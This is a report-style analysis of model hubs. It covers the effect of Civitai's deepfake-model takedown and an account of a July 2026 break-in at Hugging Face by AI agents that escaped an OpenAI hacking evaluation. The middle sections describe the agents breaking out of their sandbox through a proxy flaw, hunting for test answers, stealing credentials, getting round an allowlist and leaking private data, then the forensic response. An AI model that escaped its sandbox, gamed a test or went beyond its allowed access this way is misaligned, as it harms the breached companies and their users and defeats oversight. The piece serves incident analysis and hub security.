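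### How much disappeared

The 5,000 copies on Hugging Face were about a tenth of what Civitai had deleted. The share that survived is certainly higher, because the archivists were still uploading models in July 2025 and other copies remained on people's computers. Since 2024 Civitai had also offered private storage that let users keep a model after the site deleted it. Still, the ban made the models harder to find. People who could once search a popular site for a celebrity's name and see sample images now had to know about a separate index to find the same file.

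This extra effort matters if many users are casual, as the requests to AI Forensics' Spaces suggest. Those visitors used whatever tool was available, and some would probably have given up if it had blocked their requests. A few hubs also seem to meet much of the demand. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) traces a disproportionate share of sexual AI video to a small number of models, whose variants spread mainly through a few sites, including Civitai. If those sites acted together, most users would be affected.

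Some of these models have since moved to services that run them online, so customers don't need to download them. Wang and colleagues found 3,930 of the harmful models in their study on offer from two companies that provide such services, most of them from Civitai or the archive site. As with stripped language models, a paid service is easier to supervise than a downloaded file, and the EU's ban also fits it better.

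Here too, nobody has published download figures from before and after the ban. With the list of hashes that 404 Media used, Hugging Face could at least count how many of the 5,000 copies are still on its site.

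## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and the risk of one dominant hub

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face with a malicious dataset that ran code on the company's machines. The agents had escaped from an environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. They stole credentials and reached several internal clusters (groups of servers that work as one system). Hugging Face found no changes to public models, but an attacker with the same access and a different aim might have altered files that millions of people download.

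### How the agents got in

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI (2026) ran it with several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, after reducing their tendency to refuse such work. The test machines had no direct internet access and could only install software through an intermediate server. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in that server's software and used it to get online. As Willison notes in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), the software was Artifactory, made by JFrog, which also supplies one of Hugging Face's scanners.

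The agents guessed that Hugging Face might store the solutions to the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they had set up an improvised message board, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there had never been solved by an OpenAI model. Most of the agents already had the answer but believed the grading program would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the break-in did not improve their scores. Redwood Research, which investigated the case with the evaluation group METR and took no payment from OpenAI, puts the number of agents at roughly 1,200.

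| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 | Agents take over a customer's program on Modal, another cloud service, and use it as a base |
| 10 | They find 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed on the internet |
| 11 | They read secrets from Hugging Face's processing machines and run code there |
| 12 | They reach several clusters and take more credentials |
| 13 | Hugging Face's record of the attack ends |
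| 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 | OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert |
| 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 27 | Hugging Face publishes a technical timeline |

Hugging Face stopped the attack without OpenAI's help. According to Willison's summary of OpenAI's later video about the case, OpenAI learned of its own role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so because the attackers had used them.

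### What the agents reached

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of one, according to OpenAI. They collected credentials for databases, cloud services, code repositories and Hugging Face's messaging system. The forum post *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* by skybrian quotes Hugging Face's estimate that the agents spent about two and a half days inside its systems.

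The agents took little with this access. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the timeline's summary, which lists five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a related test. The agents also read some technical records of searches. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol agents then copied some of the private test data into a public dataset on the site.

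Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces. The company also checked its published software packages and the images it uses to set up servers, and found them clean. The packages run on the computers of people who load models, so a malicious version could have infected users even if every model on the site was safe.

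This evidence is good but has gaps. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions, many of them from logs it retrieved from the agents' base outside its network, but it may not have recovered them all. The security company Elastic notes that the agents left encryption keys behind and repeated steps that had already succeeded, which made the reconstruction easier. A careful attacker would probably have left fewer traces.

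Hugging Face fixed both flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also tightened the rules on what can run in its clusters. The agents had done much of their work over a weekend, and the company changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day. As a precaution, it advised users to replace their access tokens, the keys that let programs use an account.

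### Why processing uploads exposes a hub

Visitors expect to browse and search Hugging Face's datasets in a web browser, so its machines have to read files from strangers and convert them to a common format. A site that only stored and distributed files would have little reason to open them. A flaw in the program that reads uploads can let a file attack the hub in much the same way as a malicious pickle file attacks a user.

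The agents exploited two such flaws. One let a dataset refer to other files on the machine, so the processing program returned private files, including passwords, keys and the program's own source code, as if they belonged to the dataset. The other let text in a dataset's settings run as code. It resembled the 2024 flaw in how llama-cpp-python handled chat templates.

According to Elastic, one of Hugging Face's existing defences, an allowlist of web addresses, blocked the agents' first attempt. They had tried to make the processing machine fetch secrets from the cloud service's internal address. When that failed, they turned to files already on the machine.

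A hub can process uploads more safely by assuming that some will take over the machine that reads them. It can run each job on a temporary machine that has no useful credentials and no route to other systems, then delete the machine afterwards. A malicious dataset could still run code there, but there would be little to steal. This costs more than running many jobs on one machine.

Scanning needs the same precaution. The pickle scanner DITTO opens each file with the model's own software library. A hub that ran GGUF conversions itself, or tested whether uploaded models refuse harmful requests, would also have to process files from strangers. These checks could protect users, but each would give attackers another program to target.

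### Reconstructing the attack with an open-weight model

Hugging Face's monitoring system uses language models to sort security alerts, and it detected the break-in by connecting several alerts. The company then had to work out what the attacking agents had done. Reading the log's 17,000 events at one minute each would take a person about 283 hours, or seven working weeks. Hugging Face gave the log to AI agents, which rebuilt the sequence of events, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from actions meant to distract. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of days.

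Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests. The log was full of real attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish investigating an attack from planning one. The company switched to Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from reaching another company.

Hugging Face adds that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It recommends that defenders choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. This is sensible, but a company that cannot afford the hardware for a large model would need another solution, such as having model providers approve its security team in advance. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme for trusted security users only after the attack.

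The case also supports keeping copies of important models outside the hub. If Hugging Face had shut down its site during the investigation, other companies could have used GLM-5.2 in their own emergencies only if they had already downloaded it or could get it elsewhere.

### How far tampering could have spread

Hugging Face holds about 90% of the model repositories on the three large general hubs, based on the latest count for each. Counts by Siddiq and colleagues across five hubs give 89%. These figures don't measure how much each hub is used. Many repositories are tests or near-copies that hardly anyone uses, and ModelScope, by its own count, has more users than Hugging Face. No public figures compare total downloads across the hubs.

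Downloads of individual models give a better idea of how widely a tampered file could spread. In the study by Qin and colleagues, the most popular pickle file from a well-known publisher had 7.2 million downloads a month, or about 240,000 a day. If an attacker had replaced that file for two and a half days, people and programs would have downloaded the malicious version about 600,000 times. The 31 fake Qwen2 repositories had about 32,000 downloads altogether.

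Alibaba's whole Qwen family of models had about 2.045 billion downloads from Hugging Face in 2026. Even if that total covers a full year, it averages about 5.6 million a day, or 14 million in two and a half days.

The number of infected computers would have been much lower, because many downloads are automated or repeated. Most popular models are also available as safetensors files, which run no code. An attacker could still have changed a chat template or a model's weights, but it is harder to take control of a computer that way. Hugging Face or a publisher might also have noticed the change within hours.

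It is also unclear whether the agents could have made such a change, because nobody has shown that the stolen internal credentials allowed them to rewrite any model on the site. The 14 exposed user credentials did allow changes to files, but probably only in repositories those users controlled. Short-lived keys like those on PyPI would have reduced that risk.

A publisher's own signature could have revealed altered files, because the key needed to make a new signature is not on the hub. Requesting a specific commit would have helped only if the user's software recalculated the hashes itself. Otherwise, someone who controlled the hub could have sent different files.

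### Nvidia's purchase

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. About $11.9 billion would go to shareholders and up to $1 billion would be used to retain employees, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). As of 4 December the companies still expected to complete the deal in the first half of 2027, if regulators approve. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said that Huang's brief departure from Nvidia in November had not stopped the deal.

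Huang promised that Hugging Face would stay open to every model builder and that developers could keep using other companies' chips and cloud services. He also said Nvidia's engineers and infrastructure could improve the site's reliability and safety. According to the German broadcaster DW, Delangue told CNBC he wanted to continue running an "independently neutral platform" within Nvidia.

Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep these promises, since developers who use rival chips might leave if the site favoured Nvidia's. But it would have reasons to bend them. It publishes more open models and data on Hugging Face than any other company, so it would run the site where its own models compete for attention. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) points out that Nvidia would also see which models are becoming popular and which datasets its customers download.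 It could use that information to plan its products without breaking any promise about access.

The US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals, as Stan reports in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026), citing Reuters. Even if regulators were satisfied that the purchase would not harm competition, most of the world's open-weight models could still be on a site that one break-in could compromise.

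### One well-funded hub or several independent ones

Security has large fixed costs, which favours a single hub. A site with 3 million repositories needs many more computers for scanning than one with 100,000, but both need people who can respond to an attack at the weekend. Hugging Face noticed the agents and removed them within days. A smaller hub might have taken longer, and most of Hugging Face's competitors document little or no scanning. With a single hub, one report would also be enough to get a malicious file removed, and the hub could warn everyone who had downloaded it.

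Nvidia's money could strengthen this case by helping Hugging Face pay for isolated machines to process uploads and more reviewers for custom loading code. Nvidia also signs every model it publishes in its own catalogue, and Hugging Face could use that experience. But Hugging Face's size and multiple scanners did not keep the malicious dataset out in July.

Having several hubs would limit the damage from any one break-in and give investigators copies to compare. If a model had the same hash on three hubs and a different one on the fourth, investigators would know to check the fourth, and users could download the model from another hub in the meantime. This works only if the copies are independent, because a hub that automatically copied every change would copy the tampering too.

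Dividing models among hubs does not by itself reduce the average risk. Suppose the choice is between a single hub with a 2% chance of a serious break-in each year and five hubs that each serve a fifth of users.

| Arrangement | Yearly chance for each hub | Chance that at least one hub is breached | Average share of users exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hub | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Five hubs, equally secure | 2% | 9.6% | 2% |
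| Five hubs, less secure | 4% | 18.5% | 4% |

With equal security, five hubs would have more break-ins than one, but each would affect fewer people. If smaller budgets double the risk at each hub, the average user is worse off. The main benefit of having several hubs is that they are extremely unlikely to all be broken into in the same year, provided the attacks are independent. They may not be, because different hubs can have similar flaws, as Hugging Face's and ModelScope's libraries did.

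A single hub would also be a more attractive target. The agents chose Hugging Face because they thought it might have the answers they wanted, a reasonable guess given how much the site hosts. They also took over the program on Modal and got into accounts elsewhere, so smaller services were not safe either. More attacks of this kind are likely. DW mentions similar episodes at Anthropic and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and OpenAI expects other companies' models, including open ones, to have comparable abilities soon.

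Better security would not stop a dominant hub's owner from removing a lawful model under commercial or political pressure, and most users would then lose their usual source of it. If an American owner removed Chinese models because of security concerns in Congress, ModelScope would probably still offer them. But an independent hub can also keep a harmful model available after another hub removes it.

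The July case only weakly supports the view that concentration is the greater danger. It shows that attackers can get deep into the largest hub, but the agents in this case were looking for test answers and changed no public models. By contrast, the malicious files and likeness models that stayed online elsewhere after a takedown reached users. A disaster at a dominant hub could be far larger than any of those cases, but there are too few examples to estimate how likely it is.

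Hubs could reduce that danger without splitting up their collections if independent organisations kept copies of the most important models and a public record of the hashes of everything else. A SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes, so at ten files per repository, the hashes for Hugging Face's 3.27 million repositories would need only about 1 GB. Files in an existing commit should never change, so a mismatched hash would be a strong sign of tampering. The organisations would have to record the hashes before an attack and keep them on systems the hub does not control.
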